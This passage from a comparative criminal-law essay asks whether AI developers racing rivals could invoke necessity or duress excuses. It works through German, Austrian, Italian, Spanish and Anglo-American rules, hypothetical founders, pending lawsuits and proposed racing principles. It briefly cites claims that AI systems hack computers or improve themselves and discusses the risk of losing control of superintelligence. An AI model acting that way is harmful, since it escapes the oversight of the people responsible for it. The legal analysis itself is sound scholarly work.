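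The developer must also intend a rescue. Mixed motives are allowed, so profit alone does not rule out the excuse. Elon Musk's account of why he entered the field is more of a problem, because wanting to take part in something that will happen anyway is different from wanting to prevent it. *Making Sense of the Death Race*, a page that accompanies the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, quotes him as saying in June 2025 that he had realised "it's happening whether I do it or not". He said he could be a spectator or a participant, and preferred to participate.

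### Leaving, slowing down, coordinating and asking for help

Jacob Coxon, a researcher, left Anthropic in September 2026 because he thought that neither it nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". Leaving ends a person's own part in the wrong, but it does not make a rival's AI safer. Section 35 excuses an act only if the danger could not be averted another way, so a developer can fairly object that leaving would not avert it, unless all the developer stands to lose is money.

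Slowing down is a better alternative, and developers already do it. In early December 2026, according to AsiaOne, Anthropic announced that it would wait 14 days before using new models to help build their successors. Its policy also commits it to delay when it has a clear lead or when its competitors have strong safeguards that it has yet to match. In other situations, it promises only to "strongly consider" a pause.

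These steps matter because a person in danger must choose the least harmful of equally effective means. The excuse could therefore cover only as much speed as the danger requires. If a developer can wait two weeks without handing the lead to someone more careless, it has no excuse for not waiting, and the same is true of each further week until the delay would make people less safe.

Coordination looked more promising after 12 September 2026, when Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman and Musk, who owns xAI, quickly agreed, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*. If the heads of three competing companies all want to slow down, none of the companies can easily claim that the other two leave it no choice.

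The developers can still point out that a public statement binds nobody, that antitrust law may restrict what competitors can agree, and that Chinese developers had not joined them. Martin, in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, thinks the companies' incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. An expert in CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) thinks it could be harder to achieve than the Cold War nuclear treaties. But a German court would want concrete facts before it dismissed coordination as a doubtful remedy, and a serious but failed attempt to coordinate would be better evidence than a forecast.

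The developers' case is strongest on government help. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing AI development, whereas the cannabis grower who lost his case had never gone to the police. Amodei thinks the chances of China joining a pause are "very low" but says "we should try". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, however, has said "We can't pause."

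It is less clear how sincerely the developers asked. Curi and colleagues quote Alex Bores, a New York legislator, on the "long history" of technology companies that take one position in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. A developer that lobbied against safety rules could not claim to have sought official protection. German judges would probably examine this closely, since they expected even a frightened man in Hamburg to think through his options before he knelt on his friend. A company with months to decide and policy experts on staff has much less reason to overlook an option.

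### Reasons to race that are reasons not to

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, challenge the idea that a race leaves no alternative. They write about states racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. The case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and understand this. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument, but conclude from them that states should not race.

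If a state is about to gain such an advantage, its rivals have reason to attack its data centres before it succeeds. If the AI could defeat a superpower's army, losing control of it would be catastrophic for its makers too, and a race leaves them less time to learn how to control it. If they do control it, the few people in charge could overpower their own country's institutions and end the democracy the race was meant to protect.

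Katzke and Futerman conclude that the states are in a trust dilemma, not a prisoner's dilemma. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, no matter what the other does. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint if the other is restrained, and races only because it fears the other will. In their illustration, each side scores 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, the racer scores 2 and the other scores 0.

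If the other side holds back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. Holding back is better if *p* is greater than 1/9. A treaty could therefore work even if each side had only limited means of checking that the other complied.

The numbers are invented, and the paper also gives a contrary example, in which building superintelligence looks rational. In that example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not, and it regards both outcomes as equally terrible. Katzke and Futerman reply that both states would still prefer an agreement under which neither builds it.

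A company is in a weaker position than a state because it cannot sign a treaty or inspect a foreign data centre, and it has several rivals. It may also expect to make a fortune by winning, which makes restraint less attractive than in the model. A company would naturally reply that its own restraint would change little. *If Anyone Builds It* describes how an OpenAI researcher who recognises the danger might reason that Google would carry on if OpenAI shut down. The page argues that such reasoning probably does not explain most developers' behaviour, because people who sincerely feared both a race and a Chinese victory would at least raise the idea of a treaty. That criticism is somewhat weaker now that several leading developers have called for international coordination.

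But the reply also undermines the excuse. If one developer has so little influence that the race would not slow if it stopped, it is hard to see how continuing protects anyone from the others. And if its work does make a difference, showing restraint would probably make a difference too.

A careful developer can escape this only if its safety work protects people a great deal and the rest of its research speeds up the race very little. That is possible, but Pachocki describes progress on alignment and monitoring as "very intertwined" with general progress in AI. If so, a developer can hardly do much of either without adding to the other.

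### Decisions made months in advance

Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's assurance that people there still "decide whether to scale, pause, or deploy systems". Such decisions take planning, so they seem very different from two men's struggle over a plank. German criminal lawyers have discussed a similar problem with driverless cars.

If a driver suddenly meets a deadly obstacle and steers onto the pavement, killing a pedestrian, she acts unlawfully, but section 35 can excuse her. Suppose an engineer wrote a rule months earlier that makes a driverless car steer onto the pavement and kill a pedestrian to save several passengers. Many German writers consider the rule unlawful, for much the same reason that the switchman may not divert the train. They would probably refuse to excuse the engineer and the managers, because none of them is in acute distress when they act. Prosecutors could then charge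 them with intentional killing.

That reason is not entirely convincing, since section 35 also covers people who act calmly. More importantly, the engineer is in no danger. The crash may never happen, and if it does, it will threaten strangers. An AI developer who believes that a rival's system could kill everyone expects that she would die too, so her claim is better than the engineer's. But she has just as much time as the engineer, and each month that passes makes it harder to argue that she had no other way out.

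Another view in the German debate is that the engineer's rule can be lawful. When she writes it, nobody knows who will be the pedestrian and who will be in the car, and the rule lowers the risk for everyone. She could refuse to work on such cars, but that would leave the roads to human drivers, who cause most accidents.

AI developers might prefer this argument because it would make their conduct permissible, so they would not need an excuse. But it works for cars because there are accident statistics to compare and the authorities decide which vehicles may use the road. No comparable figures show that one more frontier developer makes everybody safer.

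### When the developer is a company

A company has no life or limb to lose, so under section 35 its bankruptcy counts as a loss of assets, even if people call it an existential threat. The excuse can apply only to individuals, such as the executive who approves a training run or the engineer who starts it.

German criminal law does not punish companies, but the authorities can impose a regulatory fine on a company if one of its managers commits an offence that breaches the company's duties or enriches it. The usual maximum is €10 million for an intentional offence and €5 million for a negligent one, although the authorities can exceed this to take away the profit from the offence. The company can be fined only if a manager was at fault, so an excuse for that manager would normally protect the company too, unless another manager was to blame.

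Moral judgment of the company also depends on whose fear it offers as an excuse. A junior engineer may be terrified of what a rival will build, but she can hardly claim that her own work keeps the rival's AI from killing people. Executives can claim this more plausibly of their own work, but they are also the people who could have slowed the company down.

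## Judging developers who helped create the race

Some executives who say that rivals leave them no choice helped create the competition with those rivals. Whether this should count against them matters only if the race excuse meets the conditions of section 35. That is doubtful, but let us assume it here.

No court or scholar appears to have applied a rule on prior fault to an AI developer. The conclusions below are analogies from cases about boats, loans and drug couriers, and some stretch the rules well beyond their wording.

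### Three founders and an unsafe release

Only individuals can have the excuse, so each developer in the comparison is the person who runs a company.

- The announcer founds a laboratory and declares that it will build the world's most powerful AI before anyone else does. She expects other companies to take up the challenge, and they do.
- The counterweight thinks that the companies already racing are careless. She founds a laboratory to compete with them, hoping that a safer company near the front will influence the rest.
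- The researcher runs a small company that makes translation software, and she publishes the method behind it. Larger companies discover that the method can produce far more powerful AI and start to race. Her company knows the method best and ends up among the leaders.

Years later, each of them approves the release of an unsafe system because a careless rival is about to release a worse one. The developer's system kills several strangers. We assume that the rival's system threatened her and her children, that her own release reduced this danger, and that nothing milder would have worked. The table shows whether she would lose the defence because of her earlier conduct.

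| Rule | Announcer | Counterweight | Researcher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, bare causation | Caused the danger | Caused it if her entry made the rival hurry | Caused the danger |
| Germany, breach of duty with foreseeability | Depends on whether starting the race was careless | Depends on her reason and her precautions | Did not cause it |
| Austria | Loses the excuse unless the law recognises her reason | Probably keeps it | Keeps it |
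| Italy | Probably loses the defence | Depends on whether her entry made the rival hurry | Keeps it |
| Spain | Keeps it unless she intended the emergency | Keeps it | Keeps it |
| *Hasan*, by analogy | Loses the defence | Loses it | May lose it for staying in the race |
| Model Penal Code, by analogy | Loses it if starting the race was reckless | Probably keeps it | Keeps it |

The researcher's case is a good argument against a test based on causation alone. She published a useful method and had no reason to expect a race. But the race would not have begun when it did without her paper, so she caused the danger in the same sense as the announcer did.

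Oddly, the counterweight might have a stronger claim to be excused than the researcher on this reading. The rival was already racing when the counterweight arrived. If it would have built the same system just as soon without her, her entry did not cause the danger.

The announcer could similarly argue that somebody else would have started the race. Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, a study of failures in large organisations, objects that if this argument clears one person, it also clears everyone else who might have done the same thing, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary in the absence of any other sufficient cause. Thompson writes about officials and executives, but the point seems to carry over to laboratories. On this test, the announcer caused the race even if another founder was ready to give a similar speech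 the following week.

Her plea about the unsafe release is slightly different, because she says that someone *worse* would have gone ahead. This cannot clear everybody, since no one is worse than the most careless company. But every company can believe that another is the most careless, so in practice they might all rely on the argument and go ahead.

Even if the announcer caused the danger, a German court would still have to ask whether she could be expected to accept it, given that it also threatens her children. On the prevailing view, the father who carelessly left two life jackets ashore is still excused if he takes his colleague's to save his daughter. A danger to everyone threatens every founder's family, so the same reasoning could excuse almost any founder who was merely careless. It helps the announcer less, because she expected the race when she started it. She is closer to a father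 who left the life jackets behind on purpose, planning to take his colleague's.

The Austrian rule applies to people who knowingly exposed themselves to the danger. The rule fits the announcer if she knew how dangerous the race would be. It fits the counterweight badly, because the rival's AI already threatened her and everyone else, and founding a laboratory exposed her only to the pressure to compete. Even if a court took a broader view, her wish to make AI safer resembles the reason someone has for entering a burning house to save a child.

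An Italian court would first have to identify the danger the developer was trying to escape, as the Court of Cassation did for the migrants on the *Vos Thalassa*. Here that danger is the careless rival's system. The announcer might admit that she caused a race but argue that the rival is responsible for its own carelessness. Her argument is weaker because she counted on rivals responding to her. The counterweight can make the same argument with more force, unless her company's progress led the rival to cut its safety tests.

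Under Spanish law, the announcer's defence depends on what she intended. She expected a race and may have wanted one, perhaps because it would attract investors, but she probably did not want an emergency in which she would have to endanger strangers. She therefore keeps the defence on the narrow reading of the Spanish clause. She could still be guilty of negligent killing if starting the race was itself careless towards the people who died.

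*Hasan* fits developers least well, because their rivals are not criminals and have not threatened anyone, and English law does not allow duress as a defence to murder. If we borrow only its test of foreseeable compulsion, the rule is very strict. The counterweight loses the defence, as the announcer does, because she knew she would come under pressure, and her good intentions make no difference. Even the researcher, who did not foresee the race when she published her paper, could lose the defence, because the rule also covers people who *remain* in bad company and she could see the race once it had begun.

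The duress defense in section 2.09 of the Model Penal Code requires unlawful force, and releasing a competing product is not force. Applied by analogy, the section is more favorable than *Hasan* to a developer who entered the race as a counterweight. It denies the defense to someone who recklessly put herself in the situation, and recklessness means disregarding an *unjustifiable* risk, so a jury would have to consider why she entered the race before calling her reckless.

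### What duty a founder could breach

Founding an AI laboratory is lawful. A court that asked only whether the danger was foreseeable would find that the announcer caused it, since she expected the race. If the court also required a breach of duty, it might have to excuse her because she broke no rule. This is the main difficulty in applying the breach-of-duty reading to AI, and whether she is excused depends on what counts as a duty.

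One possible source is a lawsuit that the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits filed in San Francisco on 12 November 2026. According to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026), the groups accuse five companies of unfair business practices that create a public nuisance, meaning harm to public health and enjoyment. They want a court to stop the companies from further developing the most advanced models.

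Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists the practices that the plaintiffs call unlawful. Most concern what AI systems do now, such as hacking other people's computers or improving themselves. Only one, developing artificial general intelligence (AGI), could apply to the founding of a company. The plaintiffs define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds people in most or all cognitive domains. If developing it is unlawful, someone who founds a laboratory to build it sets out to breach a duty.

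But no court appears to have accepted this theory yet. It would be harsh to apply it to someone who founded a laboratory years ago, when a careful lawyer could have told them that the plan was legal.

Professional standards are another possible source. *Mele's Digital Zygote*, a paper on responsibility for neural networks, discusses the view that developers would be to blame for falling short of accepted standards for training and evaluating AI, if such standards existed. They would help a court judge the unsafe release, but would be less useful for judging the announcer's speech, which she gave before she had trained anything.

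The same paper points out that the usual argument for calling developers negligent depends on foreseeability, which the nature of neural networks seems to rule out. A developer that announces it intends to win the race cannot rely on the unpredictability of networks, because it is fairly easy to predict how a competitor will respond to the announcement.

The best candidate is ordinary prudence. The sailor who left his life jacket ashore broke no law either, and the borrower was free to take a loan from violent people. Hirsch requires only that the person was objectively careless. The test is therefore what a careful person would have done in the announcer's place, and a careful person takes her own beliefs into account. If the announcer thinks that AI might kill everyone, and that a race would leave less time to make it safe, she is careless to start one without some way of slowing it down.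 Someone who gave the same speech while reasonably believing that AI was harmless would not have been careless.

This seems to punish frankness, since a founder who warned the public is easier to convict of carelessness than one who never mentioned the risk. The objection would be serious if the test depended only on the founder's actual beliefs. But the breach-of-duty reading is objective and also covers risks that a careful person in her position would have noticed, so a founder gains little by keeping quiet once others have published warnings.

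A defender of the announcer could add that the law permits many dangerous activities because they are useful, and that governments have encouraged AI companies. This is a good argument about ordinary risks. People accept that cars kill some pedestrians, and a carmaker does not breach a duty by entering the market. It is harder to argue that society has accepted a risk to its own existence, particularly if the public had no say.

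A court could also consider what the announcer did after the founding. She raised money for more computers, set release dates and decided how long to test each model. Some of these decisions may have been careless even if the founding was not, and each may have pushed her rivals to go faster. But a decision to shorten the tests on the system that killed people can hardly count as prior fault, because it is part of the wrong she wants the court to excuse. Similarly, the forms that Todt filled in once he knew what Berlin wanted them for were part of his crime.

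### What the leaders' warnings prove

Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes warnings by the heads of the companies the nonprofits are suing. In February 2015, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Later that year he helped found OpenAI. In 2014, Elon Musk, another founder, had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

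These are useful evidence of foresight because the two men spoke before they founded the company. Other warnings in the complaint came too late to show foresight at the founding, but they show what the speakers knew when they made later decisions. Dario Amodei put the chance that AI will go "really, really badly" at about 25 percent in 2025, four years after he co-founded Anthropic. A Google DeepMind paper on AI that might "permanently destroy humanity" also dates from 2025. In the most recent warning, a stock market filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic wrote that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

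Even the early warnings are limited evidence of prior fault. They show that the speakers foresaw danger from AI, but not that they foresaw a race or that they would one day feel forced to release something unsafe because of a rival. On Hefendehl's reading of section 35, prior fault requires that the person could have foreseen the need to harm others. Altman's best-known remark from 2015 comes a little closer to showing such foresight. He said that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" but that there would be "great companies created" in the meantime. He evidently expected businesses to go ahead despite the danger, but he did not mention competition between them.

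A stricter critic could use Thompson's account of negligence. Thompson holds an executive negligent if she should have known that mistakes of a certain kind were probable, even if she did not foresee the particular one that led to disaster. His example is strong incentives to finish a job quickly, which make it more likely that safety will suffer. A founder who knows that the technology is dangerous and expects to compete for investors and customers has most of the information she needs to see that such mistakes are probable. This argument seems right for the announcer. Whether it is right for Altman or Musk depends on what they expected other companies to do, and a founding document or a pitch to investors would be much better evidence of that than a warning about doomsday.

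The warnings can also help the defence. If the counterweight said from the start that AI could kill people, her warnings prove she knew the risk, but they also make it more believable that she entered the race to reduce it.

### The counterweight's reason

A doctor who took a post in the Nazi killing programme in order to rescue patients would have had an adequate reason for entering the conflict. The counterweight developer gives much the same reason for joining the race. Her case is weaker in one respect, because the doctor could save people by removing names from a list, while she has to build another dangerous system.

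A surgeon may perform a risky operation on a patient who would otherwise die, but normally needs the patient's consent. A developer who compares herself to that surgeon does not have the consent of the people her system might kill, and many of them would probably choose another way to reduce the danger, such as a treaty.

William Saunders, who worked on safety at OpenAI for three years before resigning, has proposed conditions that could help decide when her reason is adequate. His *Principles for the AGI Race* defines racing as doing something that would otherwise be bad because you think the world will be better off if you win than if someone else does. By this definition the counterweight is racing from the day she opens her laboratory, even if nobody speeds up because of her.

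Saunders doesn't rule out racing. But he thinks that anyone who races should:

- write down the conditions under which they would stop, and have a realistic plan for stopping;
- keep checking how close their rivals really are;
- compare the harm of a rival's victory with the risks of the race itself;
- make a serious attempt at alternatives such as negotiation, even if success seems unlikely.

He also wants overwhelming evidence of a net benefit before anyone imposes a significant risk on others. An estimate that the benefits are 1.1 times the costs would not be enough, since it could easily be wrong. An estimate of ten times might be enough if independent people had reviewed it.

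These principles are one former employee's and not a legal standard, but a court could ask about such things. A founder who met all of them would have a strong claim to an adequate reason. A founder who only felt sure that she was more responsible than her competitors would not, because nearly everyone in the industry could say that. The claim also becomes weaker with each company that makes it. A new laboratory that enters as a counterweight adds another rival to the existing ones, and its success may persuade the next founder that another careful company is needed.

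A developer can also lose an adequate reason for racing. Saunders recalls the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who left the American atomic bomb project once it was clear that Hitler would not get the bomb. The counterweight no longer has a reason to race once she is no more careful than her rivals, whether because they improved or because she got worse. Saunders admits that a laboratory can't realistically send everyone home, but it could stop trying to make its models more capable and work on making the existing ones more reliable.

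The condition about alternatives is awkward for developers because the law may obstruct the most obvious alternative, an agreement to slow down. In *Lawsuit Alleges Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google Made Illegal Agreement*, Eastman (2026) reports a suit over an alleged deal among laboratories on the pace of AI development. Developers now face lawsuits both for going too fast and for allegedly agreeing to slow down. If the suit over the alleged deal succeeded, a court could hardly blame the counterweight for not making such a deal. It could still consider whether she had sought a lawful version, for instance by asking a government to organise it.

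### Where the continental rules fit better

The continental rules cover dangers from any source, which is an advantage here because competitors usually put pressure on each other without threatening anyone. Under section 2.09, the race excuse would fail at the start for lack of unlawful force, so a court would never ask who began the race. Duress of circumstances and the American lesser-evil justification are both available without a threat, but the first is no defence to murder, and the second requires the developer to have prevented more harm than she caused. Neither helps us judge someone who chose wrongly under pressure she had helped to create, at least if she accepted that people might die and they did.

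A rule that rejects every plea at the same early point treats the researcher like the announcer. It seems important to distinguish between them, even if the race excuse is a bad one, as one could argue in defence of early rejection.

The German rule also allows a court to reduce the blame without removing it. Thompson's discussion of "I had no choice" shows why this is useful. He argues that officials who say it usually mean they did not choose the alternatives they had to pick from. They remain responsible for what they picked, though we have to consider which alternatives were realistic. For example, he suggests that regulators may have had to let oil companies drill in deep water but could still have insisted on more spending on safety.

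The researcher did not choose the alternatives she faced, whereas the announcer helped to create them. Both may have been under the same pressure on the day of the release, but a court could reflect their different roles in creating the situation by acquitting the researcher and convicting the announcer with a reduced sentence.

German law's advantage is smaller than it looks, because common-law judges can also reduce sentences, except for murder, and people making only a moral judgement can blame someone to different degrees without a legal code. German law does add a reason for the reduction, which is that the pressure was real even though the person had helped to cause it. But a developer should not receive a reduction merely for claiming to have been under pressure. According to Claims Journal, after Florida asked a court in September 2026 to stop OpenAI from developing new models without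 outside oversight, the company said that it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A company that can pause after a lawsuit will have to explain why it could not have paused before.

An excused act is still wrongful, which matters when other people want to stop it. Engineers who refuse to help release the unsafe system and officials who block its release are preventing a wrong if the release is only excused, whereas they would be obstructing something lawful if it were justified. The nonprofits in San Francisco are asking for an order to stop, not for punishment, and a developer's fear of its rivals is no defense against such a request. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) quotes their complaint that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable.

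The best reply is that excuses have this advantage in any legal system. Canada's Supreme Court, for example, also treats necessity as an excuse that leaves the act wrong. Developers can also reply that they are seeking a justification rather than an excuse. But they would then have to show that the release did more good than harm, and could not rely on how hard it would have been to stop.

A person who is excused can also still have a duty to avert harm, as the man in Hamburg who knelt on his friend under threat could. By analogy, all three developers would have duties after the release, because each release was wrongful, even if the developer's earlier conduct was innocent. They might have to warn people, withdraw the system once the rival's system no longer posed a threat, and give outside experts whatever they needed to limit the damage. A continuing duty suits the AI race because a developer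 who can't safely leave the race today may be able to next year.

English law also imposes a duty to act on people whose own conduct creates a danger. In 1983 the House of Lords upheld the arson conviction of a squatter who accidentally set fire to a mattress with a cigarette, noticed the fire, and moved to another room without doing anything about it. The German case is useful because it shows that a court can refuse to blame someone for the act and still punish them for what they failed to do next.

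### Where they fit worse

The BGH has not defined "caused", so nearly everything in the table's German rows comes from scholars, who disagree. A developer could not use those rows to predict a verdict. England has many more decisions, but they concern gangs and drug suppliers and would not make it much easier to predict how a court would treat the founder of a lawful company. For moral judgement, the number of cases matters less than whether the reasons behind them are good.

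Wide discretion is a more serious problem, because a rich defendant who seems public-spirited might get more sympathy than he deserves. The postwar acquittals of doctors are a warning, but a stricter rule on prior fault would not have prevented most of them, because the courts' main error was accepting weak evidence about what the doctors had done and why. *Hasan* leaves less discretion, but only because it treats the counterweight exactly like the announcer.

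Discretion also lets a court distinguish a founder from the people who work for her. *Excuses, excuses* (2025), an article on the moral position of AI developers, draws on studies in which developers discussed their own responsibility. It concludes that they feel responsible for more than their assigned role, but that they lack a strong community that could examine their choices and their workplaces often make it hard to act on their values. Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects* quotes the researcher Griffin as saying, "It is always individual developers who execute the work." So an engineer should not escape all blame just because hundreds of others contributed. Still, under the test of reasonable expectation, a court could expect less of her than of a founder who chose the company's strategy.

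Because section 35 does not cover danger to strangers, a developer who wants to save humanity has to rely on the danger to her own family, which is a strange way to describe what she is doing. The Austrian, Italian and Spanish codes do not have this limit, so it is a reason to prefer them to the German code rather than to reject the continental approach. The limit may even be useful here, because almost any developer can claim to be protecting the public, and if this claim succeeded too easily, it would excuse those most convinced of their own importance.

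The American code matches the offence to the earlier fault better than German law does. A founder who was grossly careless in helping to start a race would be in the same position as the bookkeeper who went to work for robbers. If her system killed someone, she could be guilty of negligent homicide but not of murder, even if she had accepted that people might die. In Germany, if she lost the excuse, she could be convicted of intentional killing, with only a possible reduction in her sentence.

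The difference would often be smaller in practice. Many developers would probably believe that their system would not kill anyone, so a German prosecutor would charge them with negligent killing, which carries a maximum of five years in prison, or three years and nine months after a reduction. The American grading would also not help an announcer who recklessly started a race, since she would lose the defence even to a charge of murder.

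The Spanish proposal to judge the earlier conduct separately would avoid both results. In the announcer's case, the court would have to decide whether starting the race was negligent towards the people who died years later. It would have to identify the duty she breached and trace the deaths back to her speech through the free decisions of several other companies.
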